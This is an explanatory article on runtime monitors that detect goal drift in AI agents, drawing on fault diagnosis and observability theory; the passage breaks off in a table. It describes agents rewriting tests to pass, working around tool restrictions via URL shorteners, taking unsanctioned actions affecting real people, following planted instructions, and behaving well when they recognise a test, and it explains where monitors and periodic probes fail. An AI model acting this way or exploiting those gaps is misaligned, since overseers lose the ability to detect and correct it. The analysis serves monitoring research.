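# When a runtime monitor can detect AI goal drift before harm occurs

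## What goal drift is and what detecting it in time means

Goal drift occurs when an AI agent starts out pursuing the goal it was assigned and, while operating, begins pursuing a different one. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps by running code, browsing the web or sending messages, often with nobody approving the individual steps. Because agents work independently, developers now commonly pair them with a runtime monitor, which is a second program or a person that reads evidence about the agent while it works and can raise an alarm. The record is everything the monitor can read, including the agent's actions and outputs, its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before acting), system logs and sometimes its activations (the numbers the model computes internally).

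Engineers who protect chemical plants and power stations have long worked on a similar problem. When a component malfunctions, the instruments may or may not detect it, and an operator or safety device has limited time to act. The concepts these engineers use apply fairly well to AI agents, and they emphasize timing. Research on AI monitoring still has many questions about timing to settle. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), on the validation of AI agents, lists as an open problem the question of which monitors can detect drift "early enough to trigger containment" before small deviations compound into unsafe outcomes.

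### Drift and its neighbours

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its original instructions. They describe a coding agent that is told to modify only certain files and complies at first, but gradually begins editing directories that its instructions forbid. In their own tests, language models managed a simulated stock portfolio, and the drift included failures to act. Some agents bought stocks to serve a temporary goal, reached that goal, and then did not sell the stocks as their instructions required. This kind of drift is difficult for a monitor because the log contains no forbidden action. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with newer models and found that most kept to their goal under pressure, but many adopted a weaker agent's drift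 when they took over its half-finished run.

To time a monitor, we have to treat goal drift as an event, the change of goal, because a tendency to drift has no starting time. The event's onset is the moment the change begins. Drift also has to be measured against a fixed reference, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard set by the principal, its term for the person or institution with authority to set or revise the goal. An agent that switches tasks because its principal told it to has therefore not drifted. Neither has an agent told to pursue a temporary goal, unless it fails to return to its original goal afterwards.

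Several other problems produce behaviour that looks much like goal drift from outside. The simplest is a mistake, which leaves the goal unchanged. Li and colleagues recount how Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that a fare discount was available after the trip, which the airline did not allow. The answer was wrong, but the chatbot was still answering a customer's question about fares.

Reward hacking means scoring well by means that the designer did not intend. For example, a coding agent that succeeds by passing a test can rewrite the test instead of fixing the program. The agent's goal has not changed during the run. It is still pursuing the same score, which was a poor measure of what the designer wanted. In a related pattern, an agent keeps its assigned task but breaks the limits on how to do it. This occurred in a 2026 cybersecurity test, in which the UK AI Security Institute (UK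 AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. An earlier Anthropic post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), attributes this incident and three others partly to a willingness to take harmful actions "in pursuit of a narrow task". If Anthropic's interpretation of its own model is right, the model kept its goal but broke the limits on how to pursue it, so the incident was not goal drift, however serious it was.

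An agent can also learn the wrong goal in training. Suppose every training maze had its prize in the top right corner. The agent may have learned to head for the corner, and nobody will notice until someone moves the prize. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which agents could still navigate after the environment changed, but pursued something that had only coincided with the reward in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent had the wrong goal before the run began, so the run contains no onset of drift.

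An attacker can change an agent's goal by hiding instructions in a web page or document, which the agent reads and obeys as if they came from its principal. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) treats the planted text by itself as only an attempt, which becomes drift when the agent's behaviour leaves its intended bounds. For example, a travel-planning agent that follows a malicious instruction has drifted, while a security agent that analyses the same instruction is doing its job. The paper's term, "intent drift", is wider than goal drift because it covers any single behaviour that conflicts with the agent's purpose or constraints, even a slip. This wider definition is practical, because a program can test one behaviour against a list of constraints more easily than it can establish what goal an agent is pursuing. When a planted instruction does take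 hold, the agent's goal changes in mid-run just as it does in drift without an attacker, except that someone chose the new goal and perhaps the moment.

A monitor that reads only actions can confuse goal drift with other causes of the same behavior. Suppose a coding agent opens a file outside its assigned folder. The log entry would be the same whether the agent got a path wrong, was looking for the tests in order to rewrite them, had learned in training to explore whatever it can reach, was following an instruction planted in a comment, or had drifted from its goal.

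A longer record helps a monitor tell some of these cases from drift, but not all of them. A slip tends to become recognisable after a few more steps, since an agent that still has its original goal has reason to correct it. Planted text is visible in the record if the monitor reads what the agent read. A monitor that compares the agent with its own earlier behaviour can't detect a goal learned wrongly in training, because there is no change to find. The hardest case to tell from drift is probably an agent using forbidden means to do its assigned task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, and others in which it worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. An observer who saw only the actions could conclude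 in either case that Claude was pursuing a different goal.

Confusing drift with other failures may not matter much when deciding whether to stop an agent. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies together as things that effective monitoring can detect, and an operator about to lose a database has little need to know which one is responsible. The distinction matters afterwards, because restarting the agent with a clean context may cure drift but will not remove a goal learned in training. It also matters when interpreting detection rates, because a monitor that does well on planted instructions may not detect drift that arises on its own.

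### Fault, failure and hazard

*Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of at least one characteristic property of a system from its acceptable condition. A failure is a permanent interruption of the system's ability to perform a required function. A symptom is a change in an observable quantity from its normal behaviour, and it sometimes appears after the fault but before the failure. A worn bearing in a pump is a fault, the vibration it causes is a symptom, and the pump seizing is a failure.

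*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adopts the OECD's definition of an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. An incident involves actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment.

Computer scientists add a step to the sequence. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) say that a fault causes an error, which is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the service the system delivers departs from correct service. A fault that has not yet produced an error is dormant, and many errors never affect anything outside the system. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that standards use these terms inconsistently, and the international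 standard it follows reverses the first two, defining a fault as the manifestation of an error. The order fault, error, failure suits AI agents better because it separates what has gone wrong inside the agent from what an observer could see.

Suppose a coding agent is assigned to repair a billing module, but its goal changes to tidying the whole code base. That change is the fault. The error is a plan, now part of the agent's working state, to delete a folder that looks redundant. The failure is the agent's first action outside the assignment, which may be as minor as listing the folder's contents. A hazard exists once the agent plans to delete the folder and is able to, and the folder holds the only copy of the customer records. The harm is the deletion. The symptom is whatever part of this sequence is recorded, and it is the only evidence a monitor has.

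The neighbouring cases fit the same scheme. A goal learned wrongly in training is a dormant fault, which becomes active when the environment stops resembling the training environment. A planted instruction is an external fault. Avižienis and colleagues point out that an external fault can do harm only if the system already has a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the external one in. In an agent, the vulnerability is its readiness to follow instructions it finds on a web page.

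The analogy is weak in one respect, because a worn pump usually reveals its fault by pumping less, while an agent that has drifted may work as fluently as ever. IFAC's "permanent interruption" describes drift badly, since the agent has lost no ability but no longer does what the principal asked. A monitor that watches only for poor performance may therefore miss the drift.

### The clock

In a run that ends well, the agent's goal changes (onset), the first evidence of the change enters the record, the monitor raises an alarm, and someone or something brings the agent to an effective stop. The harm that would have followed never happens. Three intervals describe this:

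- Detection delay, D, is the time from onset to alarm.
- Response time, R, is the time from the alarm to the moment the agent can do no further damage.
- Time to harm, H, is the time from onset to the first harm that nobody can undo, if nobody intervenes.

Detection is timely when

D + R < H.

The difference, H − D − R, is the warning margin. It has to be positive.

The definition of D has a standard mathematical form. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), on monitors for robots, treats a monitor as a function that turns everything observed up to time t into a score, $s(\tau_t)$, for how far the run has strayed from successful ones. The detection time is the first moment at which the score passes a chosen threshold δ:

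$$T_\delta = \inf\{t \mid s(\tau_t) > \delta\}.$$

If the score never passes the threshold, the detection time is infinite. For goal drift, D is the detection time minus the onset time. An alarm before onset counts as a false alarm, not as early detection. D includes any time when the drifted agent leaves no evidence, even though no monitor could have used that time to detect the drift.

R ends later than people tend to assume. If an operator presses a stop button but a script the agent scheduled keeps running, R has not ended. H is counterfactual because nobody observes it after a successful stop, so a designer has to estimate it in advance. It closely resembles process safety time in industrial safety, which is the time from a failure to the hazardous event if the protection does nothing.

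Dating the onset looks like a serious obstacle. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as often a gradual deterioration of intent with no abrupt break, and two careful people could place its beginning an hour apart. For the margin this turns out not to matter. D and H both run from onset, so onset drops out of the subtraction:

H − D − R = (time of harm − time of alarm) − R.

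If an investigator places the onset ten minutes too late, D and H both come out ten minutes too short and the margin stays the same. But if someone takes D from one experiment and H from another, and the investigators dated the onset differently, the margin will be wrong because D and H are measured from different starting points.

The condition also separates monitoring that detects drift before harm from monitoring that may detect it only afterwards. UK AISI defines monitorability as how far people can work out, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as they intended. This definition sets no deadline, so a company could fully meet it by working out on Thursday what its agent did on Monday. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a similar practice, in which AI monitors review transcripts of agents'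 work and flag suspicious behavior for human reviewers. Such a review can prevent harm only if the harm takes longer than the review. It is still worth having, since it may prevent a second deletion after the first or reveal an agent that has been doing slow damage for weeks.

Preventing harm also requires time to respond. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes a core approach in which monitors block an agent's actions before they cause harm. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) states that the purpose of its layered system is to let responders intervene before incidents escalate. In that system, people respond after the automated layers, so R includes their reaction time. An alarm raised at the harmful step leaves them no time to act. *SafetyDrift* (2026) reports that a monitor which matched keywords in each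 step could flag a run only when the agent called the dangerous tool, which was often too late.

Published accuracy figures mostly measure whether a monitor can tell good runs from bad ones, not how long before harm it can do so. Copty and colleagues tested a detector on more than 10,000 executed runs from AgentDojo, a test environment for agents. It scored 0.949 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. The score is good evidence that the records of those runs contained enough information to separate good from bad. But the detector judged behaviour after execution, so the score doesn't show how early in each run that information was available.

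### A worked example

A monitor reads an agent's log every 5 minutes and takes 1 minute to judge what it has read. If the first drifted step enters the log at once and the monitor can recognise it, the detection delay D is at most 6 minutes. In that worst case, the step is logged just after a reading, so the monitor reads it 5 minutes later and finishes judging it 1 minute after that. A person then needs 10 minutes to stop the agent. If the harm comes 20 minutes after the drifted step, the worst-case margin is 20 − 6 − 10 = 4 minutes. If the harm comes after 12 minutes, the margin is minus 4 minutes, because the alarm sounds at minute 6 but the agent doesn't stop until minute 16.

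Small changes to the example show where the time goes. All figures are in minutes, with D at its worst.

| Case | D | R | H | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm at minute 20 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| Harm at minute 12 | 6 | 10 | 12 | −4 |
| Harm at minute 12, log read every minute | 2 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| Harm at minute 12, person stops the agent in 5 minutes | 6 | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| Harm at minute 20, first recognisable step 7 minutes after onset | 13 | 10 | 20 | −3 |

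With harm at minute 12, halving the response time is enough to prevent it, but reading the log five times as often is not quite enough, because the response takes longer than the monitoring. In the last row, the monitor and the person perform exactly as before, but they are too late because the agent spent its first 7 minutes on steps that looked like ordinary work. The earlier margin of 4 minutes could only cover a silent period shorter than 4 minutes.

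These are worst cases, and D can be shorter. If drift is equally likely to begin at any point between two readings, D is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 6 minutes. With harm at minute 12, the stop succeeds only when D is under 2 minutes, which happens one time in five. An operator who saw one successful stop might wrongly conclude that the arrangement is reliable.

The example assumes nearly everything that is hard to know about a real agent. It assumes that evidence of drift exists, but Li and colleagues show that two runs can leave identical records even though only one has drifted, and a monitor limited to the record cannot be right about both. It also assumes that the evidence appears before the harm, although the harmful act itself may be the first sign. It allows one minute to judge a single step, but a monitor may need longer when each drifted step looks only slightly odd and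 a hasty alarm may be false. Finally, it assumes that harm occurs at minute 12 or minute 20 and that a person needs 10 minutes to intervene. A real agent can send a payment or delete a folder in one call, and how quickly anyone can stop it is uncertain.

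## Whether the evidence exists: observability and diagnosability

The worked example assumed that a drifted agent leaves some sign of its drift in the log. If it leaves none, D is infinite, and reading the log more often does not help. Control engineers therefore check, before they build a monitor, whether the available measurements contain enough information for any monitor to succeed. Engineers have a theory for sequences of events such as an agent's log, but the problem is easier to see in the older theory, which uses equations.

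### Observability

Control engineers still use the definition of observability that Rudolf Kalman gave around 1960. A system's state is the list of numbers that, together with its equations, determines everything it does next. The system is observable if someone who knows the equations can work out its starting state from a long enough record of its outputs.

In the simplest case the state x changes in steps and the instruments measure an output y:

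$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t).$$

The readings are then Cx(0), CAx(0), CA²x(0) and so on. Each reading is an equation for the unknown starting state, and stacking the equations gives the observability matrix, where n is the number of variables in the state:

$$O = \begin{bmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{\,n-1} \end{bmatrix}.$$

The equations have a single solution exactly when O has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are independent. Later readings cannot raise the rank, because the rows they add are combinations of the rows already in O.

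Take a system with two variables, x₁ and x₂, where

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad O = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Suppose x₁ shrinks by 10% at each step, x₂ grows by 10%, and the only instrument measures x₁. The observability matrix O has rank 1, but observability requires rank 2. If both variables start at 1, then after 50 steps x₂ has reached 117 and the instrument reads 0.005. After 100 steps x₂ is near 13,800 and the reading is nearly zero. An operator would conclude that the system was settling down. The readings would be the same if x₂ had started at 0 and stayed there, so no analysis of them can reveal the growth.

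A hundred more copies of the same instrument would leave the rank at 1. An instrument that measures the sum of the two variables, C = [1 1], raises it to 2, and two readings are then enough:

$$x_2(0) = \frac{y(1) - 0.9\,y(0)}{0.2}.$$

The rank test does not account for noise. With both variables starting at 1, an error of 0.1 in the reading y(1) changes the estimate of x₂ by 0.5, which is half its true value.

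### Detectability, and detectable faults

Detectability is a different property from observability. In linear systems theory, a system is detectable if every part of the state that the readings miss decays to zero on its own. The system above is not detectable, because the part the readings miss grows. If x₁ were the growing variable and x₂ the shrinking one, the system would still be unobservable, but it would be detectable. The hidden x₂ would fall below 1% of its starting value after 44 steps, so an engineer could safely ignore it.

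Fault detectability concerns a particular fault instead of the whole state. A fault is detectable if it changes some measured signal. In the original system, a fault that adds 1 to x₁ at every step is detectable, since the reading climbs towards 10 and stays near it. The same fault in x₂ is undetectable because it doesn't change the reading.

| Term | Meaning | With x₁ shrinking, x₂ growing and only x₁ measured |
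|---|---|---|
| Observability | The readings determine the whole state | No |
| Detectability of a linear system | Whatever the readings miss dies away | No |
| Detectability of a fault | The fault changes some reading | Yes for a fault in x₁, no for one in x₂ |

A fault can also change a signal only briefly. Suppose a heater loses a third of its power. The room cools for a few minutes, the thermostat turns the heater up, and the temperature returns to its setting. The thermometer shows the fault only during those minutes, so someone who reads it once an hour will probably miss the fault. The heater's control signal, however, stays high for as long as the fault lasts. An agent's drift could also show only briefly in the record if the agent wrote one sentence about its new plan and then took steps that looked like ordinary work.

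Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, define the disturbances that no monitor can detect. Write y(a, u, t) for the output at time t when the system starts in state a and an unknown disturbance u acts on it. The disturbance is undetectable if, for some starting states a and b,

$$y(a, u, t) = y(b, 0, t) \quad \text{for all } t.$$

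In other words, an undisturbed system could have produced the same readings. This can happen even in a system that passes the rank test. For example, suppose the instrument measures the sum, the system starts at x₁ = 10 and x₂ = −10, and a disturbance adds 1 to both variables at every step. Then x₁ stays at 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 and x₂ stays at 1.1 × (−10) + 1 = −10, so the instrument always reads 0, as it would if the system were at rest with both variables at 0. The rank test does not rule this out because it applies only when nothing unknown is acting on the system.

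### Diagnosability

For systems that produce events, Meera Sampath and colleagues introduced the standard definition in 1995, and Cao, Shu and Lin (2023), in *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems*, restate it. The system has a finite set of states and moves between them by events, only some of which the monitor can see. The fault is an unseen event, because a visible fault would need no diagnosis. The system is diagnosable if there is a number n such that, once the fault and n further events have occurred, every run that would look the same to the monitor also contains a fault. In symbols, let s be any run that ends in a fault, t any continuation of it, and P the operation of deleting the unseen events:

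$$\exists n \;\; \forall s,t: \quad |t| \ge n \;\Rightarrow\; \text{every run } w \text{ with } P(w) = P(st) \text{ contains a fault.}$$

The definition assumes that the system never stops and never produces an endless run of unseen events, so the record keeps growing. The definition sets no limit on n, so a system can be diagnosable with n equal to a million events even if the harm comes at the tenth.

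Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives small examples. At each step a system shows the signal p or r, and at some step it may make an error that the observer cannot see. A run without an error shows p forever. The systems differ only in what follows an error. In the table, p\* marks the step where the error occurs, which the observer sees as an ordinary p.

| System | A run with an error | What the observer sees | When the observer can know |
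|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | p p p\* p r r r … | p p p p r r r … | Two steps after the error |
| Silent | p p p\* p p p p … | p p p p p p p … | Never |
| Slow | p p p\* p … p r r … | p p p p … p r r … | Eventually, with no limit on the wait |

The revealing system is diagnosable, but the silent one is not. The slow system also fails the definition, because although r always appears eventually, the wait can exceed any number of steps chosen in advance.

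A diagnoser is a program that follows the visible signals and keeps a list of every situation the system could be in. Cao and colleagues call its state normal if no situation on the list includes a fault, faulty if every situation does, and uncertain otherwise. In the revealing system, if only p has appeared, the diagnoser can rule out an error before the latest two steps but not within them. When r appears, it can confirm an error. In the silent system, it stays uncertain forever. Bollig proves that a system is diagnosable within a given number of steps exactly when there is a diagnoser that catches every error within that many steps and never raises a false alarm.

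Even a small system has infinitely many runs, so engineers can't check them one at a time. Instead, they look for a pair of runs that shows an error can go undetected. Bollig shows that an error can go undetected for D steps exactly when two runs look the same until D steps after the error, although only one of them contains it. To find such a pair, an engineer simulates two copies of the system side by side. Only one copy is allowed to make the error, and both must produce the same signal at every step. If the copies can continue this way for D steps after the error, detection within D steps is not guaranteed. If they return to a pair of states they have already been in since the error, they can repeat the loop forever, so no limit on detection time can be guaranteed.

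In the silent system, both copies show p forever, so the search finds a pair immediately. In the revealing system, the faulty copy shows r two steps after the error, when the healthy copy can show only p, so the search finds no pair. A system with 1,000 states has at most a million pairs of states, so a computer can search them quickly.

This test is hard to apply to AI agents because it needs a complete model of the system, and nobody has a list of the states and transitions of an agent built on a large language model. But proving that the record is insufficient doesn't require a complete model, because one pair of matching runs, found by any means, is enough. Failing to find a pair shows that the record is sufficient only if the search covered every run.

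Reporting delays can prevent a timely diagnosis even when the sensors record enough evidence to make one. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations* (Wang, Baldi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an air heater whose fan can clog unseen. One sensor reports dust before the clog, and another reports high temperature after it. The clog must be diagnosed within three events. If reports arrive at most two events late, the temperature report comes in time. If they can arrive three events late, the monitor may have only the dust report by that deadline, and it would have the same report if the fan had not yet clogged.

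A system can also fail the definition and still reveal most of its faults, since one bad pair is enough for failure. *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015), which grew out of work on fault detection for satellites, therefore applies diagnosability to single runs. In the paper, an alarm is correct if it sounds only when the fault has occurred, and complete if it sounds for every fault that the observations could have revealed. This standard is more useful for agents, because hardly any agent will reveal its drift in every possible run.

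### The same argument for AI agents

Li and colleagues bring this reasoning to AI in their Proposition 1, which has two premises:

1. The monitor's verdict depends only on its record, so the same record always produces the same verdict.
2. Among the runs that could occur in the deployment, there are two with the same record, and only one of them has drifted.

Whatever verdict the monitor gives on that record, it will either raise a false alarm on the clean run or miss the drifted one. The proof holds for any size of agent and any monitor design, including a committee of monitors reading the same record. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) proves the equivalent result for groups of cooperating agents, where the monitor sees only part of the group's state.

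The premise that a monitor's alarms depend only on the record is hard to escape. A supervisor who telephones the customer learns something that the log does not contain, but the call then becomes part of the record. Randomizing the alarm does not help either. If a drifted run and a clean run produce the same record, a monitor that raises an alarm on that record with probability 0.7 catches the drifted run 70% of the time and raises a false alarm on the clean run equally often.

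The premise about the runs is the one open to dispute, and Li and colleagues accept that people have to establish it for each deployment. In their example, a coding agent is assigned to update one service, which it can reach only through an alias (a name that the network translates into an address). The alias leads to the right service in one run and to a different service in the other, but the agent reads the same text and gets the same responses both times.

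This pair is valid under their definition, in which an agent's goal includes whatever its words refer to in the world. It is a weaker example of goal drift as a change during operation, because the agent's aim is the same in both runs and only the network differs. Most people would call the second run a misdirected update.

If the record contains only actions, a run in which the agent's goal has changed can look the same as one in which it hasn't. An agent that is repairing a billing module opens the module's files and runs its tests. An agent whose goal has become tidying the whole code base may start with the same files and tests. Their logs will be identical until the two goals call for different actions, which might happen after a few steps or not at all during the run.

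A more complete record leaves fewer pairs of states that a monitor cannot tell apart. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) applies observability to language models, treating the window of text that a model is working on as its state. That text and the model's weights determine what the model computes next, so the model is observable to anyone who sees all the text. It stops being observable if the developer adds a system prompt, a block of instructions that the user does not see. The researchers tried 100 different one-token system prompts on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, which are small models by today's standards. Even after 100 tokens of output, the largest group of indistinguishable prompts made up about 35% of the total for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B.

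If a monitor has the weights and all the text, including the system prompt, and the agent keeps no other memory, then two runs with the same record must therefore have the same internal state. They can differ only in the outside world, as in the alias example. So for a change inside the agent, the premise holds only when the record is incomplete. Even with a complete record, a monitor could misjudge the agent's goal, because reading a goal from a model's state is much harder than recovering the state.

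### Certifying the future

Li and colleagues show that no general procedure can determine in advance, for every system, whether an agent will keep its goal, so developers can't always replace monitoring with a proof. Their result relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

A system could start with its assigned goal and, while it works, simulate another program one instruction at a time. If the simulated program ever stops, the system permanently switches to a different goal. The system therefore keeps its goal forever if and only if the simulated program never stops. An algorithm that could correctly determine, for every system of this kind, whether it keeps its goal forever would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Combining several algorithms does not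 help, because together they are one larger algorithm.

Li and colleagues conclude from this that oversight has to check agents while they run. The advice is sound, but the theorem supports it less than it may seem to. The theorem assumes unlimited memory and an unlimited future, and it requires a correct answer for every system in the class. A developer certifying one agent for a two-hour task faces none of these conditions, and Li and colleagues note that a simulation can settle the question for any fixed number of steps. The theorem also doesn't cover procedures that may answer "don't know".

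The practical obstacles are probably that verification can take too many computing resources and that no one can simulate in advance every web page and message an agent will meet. Most language models are transformers, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports that verifying even simple properties of one restricted type of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete. This means that an algorithm exists, but the memory it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The paper adds that such results leave open whether narrower systems or properties are easy to verify.

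A runtime monitor has a less demanding task than a certifier because it only has to determine whether drift has already happened. The halting problem does not make this impossible.

### Evidence short of certainty

Proposition 1 rules out a monitor that never makes a mistake. Few operators expect one, and Li and colleagues agree that statistical detectors can be useful under stated conditions. Suppose 990 of every 1,000 drifted runs leave records that no clean run leaves, and the other 10 leave records identical to those of clean runs. The system is not diagnosable, because the definition fails if even one drifted run has the same record as a clean run. A monitor could still catch 99% of the drifted runs with no false alarms.

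Statisticians measure the overlap with the total variation distance, TV, between the records of drifted runs and those of clean runs. It is 0 if both kinds of run produce the same records equally often, and 1 if they have no records in common. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives the standard result for the best possible monitor when drifted and clean runs are equally likely:

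$$\text{probability of error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - TV).$$

In the example, TV is 0.99, so the best monitor is wrong in 0.5% of runs. If TV were 0, it would do no better than chance and be wrong in half of them.

Statistics fail completely if a well-aligned model and a badly aligned one behave identically for as long as the test lasts. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this case for tests before deployment. A badly aligned model can match a well-aligned one if it recognises the test. To show that this is possible, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply fully when its prompt openly signalled an evaluation. Its compliance was less dependable when the prompt only implied one. Because the behaviour was deliberately trained, the experiment doesn't show how often models develop it on their own.

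Measurements on agents fall between the extremes. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports detection figures of 0.66 to 0.86 for abrupt goal changes on four of five sets of real runs. Monitors that judged how surprising each step was all missed slow drift, and a check on the consistency of the whole run detected it only weakly. This fits the theory, since a slow change leaves each step nearly as likely as in a clean run, and the evidence accumulates over many steps.

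Statistical evidence also depends on an accurate baseline of normal behaviour. In the same study, a monitor calibrated on one model's healthy runs scored 0.527 on another model, where 0.5 is chance. After recalibration on the second model's healthy runs, it scored 0.885. If an operator replaces an agent's model without recalibrating the monitor, the monitor may no longer work.

Evidence of drift can also be rare. Suppose a drifted agent would act differently in only one of every 1,000 situations. The chance that m randomly chosen situations include at least one of these is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^m, which is about 10% for 100 situations. By Srivastava's formula, detecting the difference with 95% probability takes ln(20)/0.001, or about 3,000 situations. The evidence exists, but a run of 200 steps will usually end before any of it appears.

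### A wider record

If two runs share a record, the natural remedy is to record more. Li and colleagues state that this works exactly when any two runs that still look the same have either both drifted or both not drifted. In the alias example, an authenticated identity for the service is enough because it separates the run that reached the right service from the one that did not. A more detailed log of the agent's own steps would not separate them. Similarly, in the linear system, more copies of the x₁ instrument did not help, but one instrument that also responded to x₂ was sufficient.

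Some security filters for agents rely on too narrow a record. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), who found that classifiers for planted instructions do little better than chance when the attacker manipulates the context around a request. They argue that a fixed policy either lets such attacks through or blocks legitimate requests. The same tradeoff applies to a monitor whenever it cannot distinguish a good run from a bad one.

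The added information can be as simple as a record of the agent's earlier behaviour. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) compares a monitor that checks each action against fixed rules with one that also keeps a profile of the agent's early behaviour. In a 300-step simulation, reading and querying tools made up 72% of the agent's actions in the first 50 steps and 26% in the last 50, while writing and sending tools rose from 20% to 70%. No action broke a rule, so the rule-checker never raised an alarm. The monitor with the profile gave the early segment a deviation score of 0.15 and the late one 0.22. Across the experiments, this kind of monitor detected the drift between 9 and 258 steps after it began.

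The comparison is less impressive than it sounds because the simulated agent had no forbidden tools to use, so the rule-checker had almost no way to raise an alarm. A change in the mix of tools also does not necessarily mean the goal has changed, since an honest agent writes more and reads less as it nears the end of a job. The experiment does show that evidence can be present in a run as a whole but absent from each of its actions, and that a monitor that discards each action after checking it loses this evidence.

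Santos-Grueiro argues that if a model recognises tests, its behaviour alone cannot establish whether it is aligned, and evaluators need some access to its internals. Srivastava calculates how many samples are enough to estimate a model's average risk in use with an imperfect probe of its internal state. For an estimate within 0.1 at 95% confidence, about 15,400 samples are enough if the probe is right on 90% of both safe and unsafe cases, and about 62,000 if it is right on 70%. This roughly fourfold increase shows how quickly internal access becomes less useful as the probe gets less accurate. Both figures apply to average risk over many inputs, so they don't establish that any single run is safe.

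### Forcing a difference

A monitor can also act on the system and watch the response. Bozzano and colleagues mention a burnt-out light bulb, which nobody can detect until someone tries to switch it on. For an agent, the equivalent test is a situation where the assigned goal and the suspected new goal would lead to different actions. An operator who suspects that the billing agent has started tidying could put an untidy but irrelevant file where the agent will come across it, because an agent still repairing the billing module would have no reason to touch that file.

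Engineers have worked out how to choose such interventions in event systems. Cao and colleagues design a controller that forces some events and blocks others to make the system's behavior reveal which type of fault it has. The controller starts only after a diagnoser has established that some fault occurred, so the harder task of detecting a fault is still left to passive observation.

How much a probe can reveal depends on the kind of system. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that adding a test signal to a linear system does not change which disturbances are undetectable, because the signal changes the output by the same amount with or without the disturbance. Language models are not linear, and one question can produce very different answers from two states that had looked alike. Liu and colleagues used optimisation to find the user prompt that best exposed a hidden system prompt in GPT-2.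 This prompt cut the largest group of indistinguishable cases to 1% of the total, far below what any of their handwritten prompts achieved, but some ambiguity remained.

That result depends on having some idea of what to look for. Srivastava considers the worst case, in which a fraction ε of all inputs are revealing and the evaluator has no information about which ones. Even if the evaluator chooses each question based on earlier answers, the probability that m questions include a revealing input is at most mε. If ε is one in 1,000, a hundred questions will find one at most 10% of the time, about the same as random sampling. An operator who can guess the likely new goal has a much better chance.

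A drifted agent might also recognise the probe and behave well until it is over, as Santos-Grueiro's model did when its prompt announced a test. Probes that resemble ordinary work are harder to recognise but more likely to disturb the work. And if a monitor plants a test file every 15 minutes and has no other way to tell drifted runs from normal ones, an agent that drifts just after one test can work undetected for nearly 15 minutes.

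## How drift shows itself and what monitors can see

An operator who plants a test file has to guess what a drifted agent would do differently. In a simulation, researchers know this because they choose both the assigned goal and the competing goal, and they can score every step.

### Measuring drift in experiments

In the trading simulation that Arike and colleagues built in 2025, the agent is instructed either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, and then news, market data and stakeholder messages push it towards the other goal. The two goals always conflict, so the portfolio shows which one the agent is following. The researchers counted wrong purchases as drift by action and failures to sell as drift by inaction. According to Menon and colleagues, who reused the simulation in 2026, the earlier study found drift in several models and attributed it mainly to pattern-matching, in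 which an agent continues the behaviour already in its context instead of returning to its instructions. The method is still useful, although those models are now obsolete.

Menon and colleagues compute a drift score at each step. Let A be the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, M the money in stocks that serve the competing goal, and B the total budget:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{A_t - M_t}{B_t}.$$

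The score runs from 0 (no drift) to 1 (a complete change of goal). With a budget of 100, the score is as follows.

| What the agent has done | A | M | Idle cash | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invested everything according to its goal | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Put a fifth of the money into the wrong stocks | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.2 |
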